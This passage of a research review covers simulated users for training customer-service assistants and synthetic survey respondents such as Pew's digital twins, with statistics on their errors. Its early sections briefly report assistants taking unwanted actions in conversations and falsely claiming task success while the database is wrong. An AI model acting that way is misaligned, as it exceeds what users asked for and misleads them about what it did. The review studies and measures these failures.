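*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* offers newer evidence on whether a better simulator produces a better assistant. The team trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4 on equal numbers of successful conversations, one using only the default simulator and the other using a mixture of the default and the evolved personas. The second version did better than the first with four difficult types of simulated customer designed by another team, with a relative gain of 17% on retail tasks and 8% on retail and airline tasks combined.

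Then 36 people held 239 conversations with the two assistants. The one trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other, and took unwanted actions in 10.2% of conversations, compared with 18.6%. An assistant trained only with agreeable customers may not learn to check before it acts.

The gain in task success is promising but uncertain. If each assistant had about half of the conversations, the difference of 6.9 points is only 1.1 times its standard error. When compared within tasks, the new assistant had a larger advantage, with twice the odds of success. The study's interface may also have favoured it. The interface revealed the customer's details piece by piece, and a language model suggested what to say next, so participants may have behaved more like the evolved personas than customers would on their own. The assistants were also trained to imitate successful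 conversations, which optimises less strongly for whatever the simulator rewards than reinforcement learning would.

### Checking an assistant before release

A developer can guard against an assistant learning the quirks of its training simulators by keeping at least one simulator out of training. The held-out simulator should use a different underlying model and, if possible, different human data, because new personas from the same generator miss the same human behaviours. If the assistant's score keeps rising with the training simulators but falls with the held-out one, it is probably learning those quirks, and the developer should stop or change the training.

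Simulated users for training should vary in how much they disclose, how patient they are and how they write, in proportions taken from human records. Seshadri and colleagues found that changing only the model that played the customer moved GPT-4o's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, so even a simple test needs several simulators. Testers should separately count conversations in which the user is happy but the database is wrong, because those would reveal false claims of success.

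The final check needs human users. Zhou and colleagues recommend running it on a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases, to see whether the ranking of assistants stays the same. The difficulty labels should come from separate runs, to avoid the selection effect described above for the hardest group. The participants should include the groups that simulators represent worst, with results reported for each group. Where the risk is low, a trial with a small share of real customers is better than role-play, because real customers know what they want.

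Small trials can detect a large drop in performance but not a modest gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 29.5% to 36.4%, a developer would need about 720 independent conversations with each assistant, roughly six times as many as the live study had. Giving both assistants the same tasks would reduce that number somewhat.

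## Replacing human participants in surveys and experiments

Recruiting hundreds of people is also expensive for pollsters and market researchers. One survey provider prices a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people in the tens of thousands of dollars, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. Several companies now offer synthetic respondents as a cheaper alternative, and tests from 2026 show fairly clearly how far these respondents' answers are from people's.

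### Pew's simulated panel

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested the idea on its own panel by building a digital twin of each participant in three surveys from January, March and April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generated the twins' answers. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), each twin's prompt contained the person's demographics and voting history, their answers to 71 questions from a 2025 survey, and a commentary on the person that GPT-5.1 wrote in the role of a social scientist. The twin answered one question at a time, in the same order and language as the person, with access to its earlier answers. The simulated samples had 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 members.

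These profiles were far more detailed than an ordinary persona prompt. But in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that over nearly 300 questions, the twins' answers differed from the public's by about 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of the questions. On a question that divides the public evenly, a random sample of 11 people would also be off by about 12 points on average.

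In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports that the error was 12.4 points for the public as a whole but larger for some groups: 16.1 for Republicans, 15.1 for Black adults and 13.6 for people with no education beyond high school.

The twins also agreed with one another far more than people do. The examples in the table are from Pew Research Center, and the one about the First Amendment is from its *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026).

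| Answer | Public | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| China benefits more than the US from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| India has been getting stronger | 30% | 88% |
| Iran's influence has stayed the same | 33% | 92% |
| The First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press | 52% | 98% |
| Sleeps 4 hours or less, or 10 or more | 7% | 0% |
| Has visited at least 10 foreign countries | 13% | 1% |

On 47% of the questions, at least one answer was chosen by no twins, although every answer was chosen by at least one person. Post-training may contribute to this because it reduces the variety of a model's answers. Another likely cause is that each twin gives only one answer. On the trade question, the most common human answer was "China", at 42%, followed by "both equally" at 24%. If every twin gave the most common human answer, 100% of them would choose "China", which is close to what Pew found.

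Models usually predict a group's percentages more accurately when asked for them directly than when they simulate each person's answers. Pew still chose twins, or simulated individuals, because they allow breakdowns by subgroup and show where a model fails. The 12-point error is therefore a fair measure of how well a model simulates individuals, but a direct forecast might be more accurate.

Some of the mismatch came from the model's competence. Almost all the twins correctly identified what the First Amendment guarantees, compared with about half of the public. People chose "not sure" on 16% of the opinion questions that offered it, while the twins chose it on 4%, even though their prompt included a statement that it was realistic not to know things.

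Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compares Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.1 on the January survey. The average error was 11.4 points for Opus and 13.3 for GPT-5.1, but the two models made different kinds of errors.

| Answer | People | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
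| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Trump voters who approve of him very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |

GPT-5.1 tended to choose answers at the ends of a scale, and Opus answers in the middle. A campaign using GPT-5.1 would conclude that nearly all Trump voters are fervent supporters, while one using Opus would conclude that half are lukewarm. Averaging the two models would give 67% for the last row, which is close to the truth, but 85% for the first, where Opus alone was almost exactly right.

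Pew had also used the January survey to choose its setup. Opus's average error was higher across all three surveys than on the January survey alone. This is consistent with slight overfitting, although the different questions in the other surveys could also explain it.

### Two studies of digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave their twins even more information. They used the Twin-2K-500 dataset, on which twins had reached about 88% of the human ceiling, and built each twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article. The questions went far beyond the well-known experiments that may have appeared in a model's training data.

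*Accuracy* is again 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. The correlation is calculated across people for each outcome, so it is high only if the twins of people who gave higher answers also tended to give higher answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
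| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of personal answers to 14 demographic facts made the digital twins practically no more accurate. It did raise the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 still means the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people.

The twins' average answers differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that surveying about 10 people would give the same error, however many twins a researcher runs. Their calculation squares an average error, which understates the effect of large errors. Comparing average absolute errors directly gives only about five people.

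The twins also behaved more rationally than their human counterparts. According to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian press account, they reproduced irrational behaviour only when a study repeated a classic experiment from the training data. They matched people with higher incomes, more education and moderate views better than they matched other people.

A study led by the researcher behind the 2023 virtual town had more favourable results. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans by voice for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The revised paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

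| Prediction from | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Compared with simulations based on demographics alone, the extra information also roughly halved several known errors in the simulated sample as a whole, including biased averages, answers that vary too little and exaggerated experimental effects.

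Giving the model a person's interview and survey answers did not improve its predictions in five economic games played for real money. The average error was 0.29 with these answers and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 when people repeated the games themselves. The simulated players stayed too close to the choice that earns the most. A person's life story may help a model predict their beliefs but not how much money they will give up.

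### How the measure affects the verdict

Park and colleagues' best result without extra training looks stronger or weaker depending on the baseline. The simulation scores 72.8%, which is 92% of the 79.5% that people achieve. But always giving the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, reaches 75% of the human score. Measured from that baseline, the simulation covers about two-thirds of the distance to human consistency, and demographics alone cover about 5%.

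Peng and colleagues' accuracy measure is even easier to score well on without knowing anything about a person. If people's answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100, an agent that always answered 50 would be off by 25 on average and score 0.75, about the same as the twins.

Correlations can mislead too. Peng and colleagues note that Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation partly because they calculated it across each person's questions. Suppose Ann rates honesty 9, taxes 5 and littering 1 out of 10, and Bob rates them 10, 6 and 2. A simulator that answers 9, 5 and 1 for both of them correlates perfectly with each person's answers, because Ann and Bob rank the three items in the same order with the same gaps between them. But since it gives the same answers for both, a researcher could not use it to find out which people favour higher taxes.

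The measure probably does not explain the whole difference. The revised study by Park and colleagues also reports a correlation of 0.64 for questions with ordered answers. It used a newer model, and its questions about politics, religion and family were closer to what people had discussed in the interviews, even after the researchers removed overlapping questions. Peng and colleagues asked about less familiar matters, such as hiring algorithms.

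A smaller study supports the idea that new situations are harder to predict. HugAgent, a benchmark from researchers at MIT and elsewhere, used interviews with 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and housing. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) that the best model was right about people's current beliefs 77.6% of the time, but was right about their answers in new hypothetical situations only 68.6% of the time. When people answered again after two weeks, their answers matched their earlier ones 85.7% of the time.

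Interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy in new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%. Longer interviews did not always help more, and one Qwen model's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as the number of rounds grew. On healthcare, GPT-4o predicted the direction of attitude changes with 88.9% accuracy, but predicted whether a person's attitude would change at all with only 49.4% accuracy. The second prediction matters more to a planner who wants to know how many people a new argument would persuade.

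### Stable answers and stated intentions

Buyers of simulated surveys often want stable results, since a poll that gives a different result each time is of little use. Jahn and colleagues (2026) repeated a survey in three waves and found that synthetic samples reproduced their own results from wave to wave better than they reproduced the results of human respondents.

A simulated poll can also be stable because its respondents vary too little. Suppose a poll that collects 1,000 independent answers to the question about trade with China is run twice. If 42% of people give a particular answer, the two results will typically differ by about 2.2 points through chance alone. If 98% of twins give it, the results will differ by about 0.6 points. The simulated poll looks almost four times as reliable because its respondents nearly all agree, yet both of its results are 56 points too high. Tuning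 a simulator for stability would therefore reward developers for removing variety.

Market researchers face another problem, because they want to know what people will buy but ask them what they would buy. In 2025, the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs tested simulated shoppers on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. They had the model write a short reaction to each product instead of giving a rating from 1 to 5. A second program compared the meaning of that reaction with reference statements for the five ratings, and turned the similarities into a probability for each rating. This avoids models' tendency to pick a safe rating in the middle.

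The simulated ratings reached about 90% of human test–retest reliability. This percentage is the correlation between simulated and human ratings divided by the correlation between two sets of human ratings. If two human samples correlated at 0.80 across products, for example, 90% would mean a correlation of 0.72 between simulated and human ratings. This is a good result for screening product ideas by stated interest, but it does not show that the ratings predict purchases.

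A simulation can match stated intentions well and still predict sales poorly. Suppose stated intentions correlated at 0.5 with sales across products, and the simulation correlated at 0.72 with stated intentions. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, the simulation's correlation with sales would be 0.36. But the two figures alone would allow any correlation from −0.24 to 0.96. Only sales data can narrow that range, just as the shopping simulator described earlier needed a real A/B test.

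### When the answer is right but the reason is wrong

A company that learns shoppers dislike a product also wants to know why. A discount may help if shoppers find the product too expensive, but it will not help much if they doubt the product's claims. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, tested whether simulated shoppers give the right reasons.

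Ninety-four Indian women rated how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreen concepts (a herbal one, a dermatologist's and an expensive Korean one) and explained why. Language models that could not see the ratings then coded the explanations for seven kinds of reason, including price, trust in the evidence and feel on the skin. The models scored each reason +1 if it favoured buying, −1 if it counted against buying and 0 if the woman did not use it.

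Pandey and Jajoo first fitted a statistical model that predicts a woman's rating from her background, the product and her reasons. Including the human reasons substantially improved predictions for women left out of the fitting. They then replaced the human reasons with simulated ones and compared the results with two controls, one with no reasons and one with reasons shuffled between women and products.

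The simulated reasons often sounded plausible but frequently repeated the product description, so a product team reading them would mostly see its own advertising copy. For example, if a description mentions Korean skincare, a simulated shopper can praise the product for being Korean, whether or not the real woman she is based on cared about that.

The comparison somewhat favours the human reasons. The women explained their ratings after giving them, so some of their reasons may be justifications rather than causes. The simulator had to guess the reasons without knowing the rating. The study is also small and covers one product category, so it is better evidence that companies should check simulated reasons than of how often those reasons are wrong.

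### Where simulation is worth using

Simulating participants can be much cheaper than recruiting people. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* mentions exploratory research that cost \$2,125 with simulated participants, compared with an estimated \$375,000 with people. Detailed digital twins of real people save less, and Pew simulated only 6,700 of the 8,512 people in its January survey because Opus 4.6 was expensive to run.

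Piloting is the easiest use to defend. A researcher might try 50 versions of a message on simulated people and test the best five on real ones. The human study will reveal any version the simulation wrongly favoured, but not those it wrongly rejected, so it makes sense to include a few rejected versions too. Nautilus raises the related worry that science as a whole may neglect the questions about which least is known if researchers pursue only the ideas that models predict well.

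Simulation also allows studies that would be unethical or impossible with people, such as exposing participants to serious harm or measuring the public's reaction to a disaster that has not happened. These results are the hardest to check because there are no human responses to compare them with. A researcher can test the same simulator on milder versions of the situation, but must still assume that its errors stay similar in more severe ones.

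Simulated polls often do best on questions for which other polls already exist. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, simulated polls came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The researchers work with Verasight, a company that sells human surveys and so has an interest in the result.

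The same team tried to rule out memory of the results as an explanation by forecasting elections that had not yet happened. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes forecasts for 14 races, made five weeks ahead with GPT-6 Sol and 1,000 simulated voters per state. The table compares them with polling averages from the same day, using preliminary results.

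| Forecast | Typical error in the margin | Average bias towards Republicans | Winners called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated voters | 8.3 points | 5.7 points | 9 of 14 |
| Polling averages | 6.4 points | 3.8 points | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight. Without the average bias, the errors would be about 6.0 and 5.1 points, so much of the difference comes from a shared lean that was stronger in the simulation. With only 14 races, the comparison is suggestive at best. The simulated voters also understated the differences between demographic groups, whereas Pew's twins tended to exaggerate them. Users therefore cannot correct for stereotyping simply by shrinking every gap between groups.

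Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that synthetic answers to an American election survey varied far less than real ones, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months. Given such changes and the many defensible setups researchers can choose from, a published match between synthetic and human answers may be hard to repeat. Wang and colleagues (2025) warned that simulations understate the differences within identity groups and sometimes describe their members as outsiders would. This harms these groups even if the national average is right, because a policy based on the simulation would ignore disagreements among their members.

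### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

A researcher who can afford some human answers can use them to correct the simulated ones. Suppose a polling company uses profiles of 10,200 people to simulate their answers to a question, and also asks 200 of the real people, chosen at random. Of these 200, 55% say yes, but 68% of their simulated counterparts do. Among the other 10,000 simulated people, 70% say yes. The simulated people evidently say yes about 13 percentage points too often, so the simplest correction lowers 70% to 57%.

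Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*. A more general version is

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+w\,(\bar S_{\text{others}}-\bar S_{\text{asked}}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average human answer, $\bar S_{\text{asked}}$ is the average for the twins of the people who answered, $\bar S_{\text{others}}$ is the average for the remaining twins, and $w$ sets how much weight the simulation gets. With $w=1$ this is the simple correction, and with $w=0$ it ignores the twins. For any fixed weight, random selection ensures that a constant bias in the twins cancels out, however large it is.

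The gain in precision depends on whether each twin resembles its own person. Let $r$ be the correlation between people's answers and their twins', $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_S$ the standard deviations of the two sets of answers, and $n$ the number of people asked. The best weight is close to $r\sigma_Y/\sigma_S$ when there are many more twins than people, and the variance of the estimate is then about

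$$(1-r^2)\,\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}.$$

If 77% of the twins in the example give the same answer as their person, $r$ is about 0.54 and the best weight is about 0.58. The estimate becomes 56%, and the margin of error is 5.8 points, down from 6.9 with the 200 people alone. Without the twins, the company would have needed about 280 people for that precision.

With the average correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, the method saves very little. A researcher would still need about 960 people to match the precision of 1,000 people without simulation. With a correlation of 0.64, the researcher would need about 590. At \$20 a person, the savings would be \$800 in the first case and \$8,200 in the second. The simple correction with $w=1$ can even increase the number of people needed. If the twins' answers vary 63% as widely as people's and $r$ is 0.20, the researcher would need about 1,145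 people for the same precision.

The method therefore saves money only if $r^2$ times the cost of the full human survey exceeds the cost of the simulation, including the profiles. A two-hour interview costs far more than an answer to one question, so building twins for a single poll would rarely save money. A company that already has a panel with detailed profiles, and can reuse them for many surveys, is much more likely to save money. It still needs human answers to each new question, because a bias measured on one question may not apply to the next.

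The correction is also limited by the quality of the human sample. If the 200 people are volunteers who differ from the rest of the panel, the correction can extend their differences to the whole population. If only 20 of them are Black adults, it can do little to correct the simulated answers of Black adults, for whom Pew found some of the largest errors.
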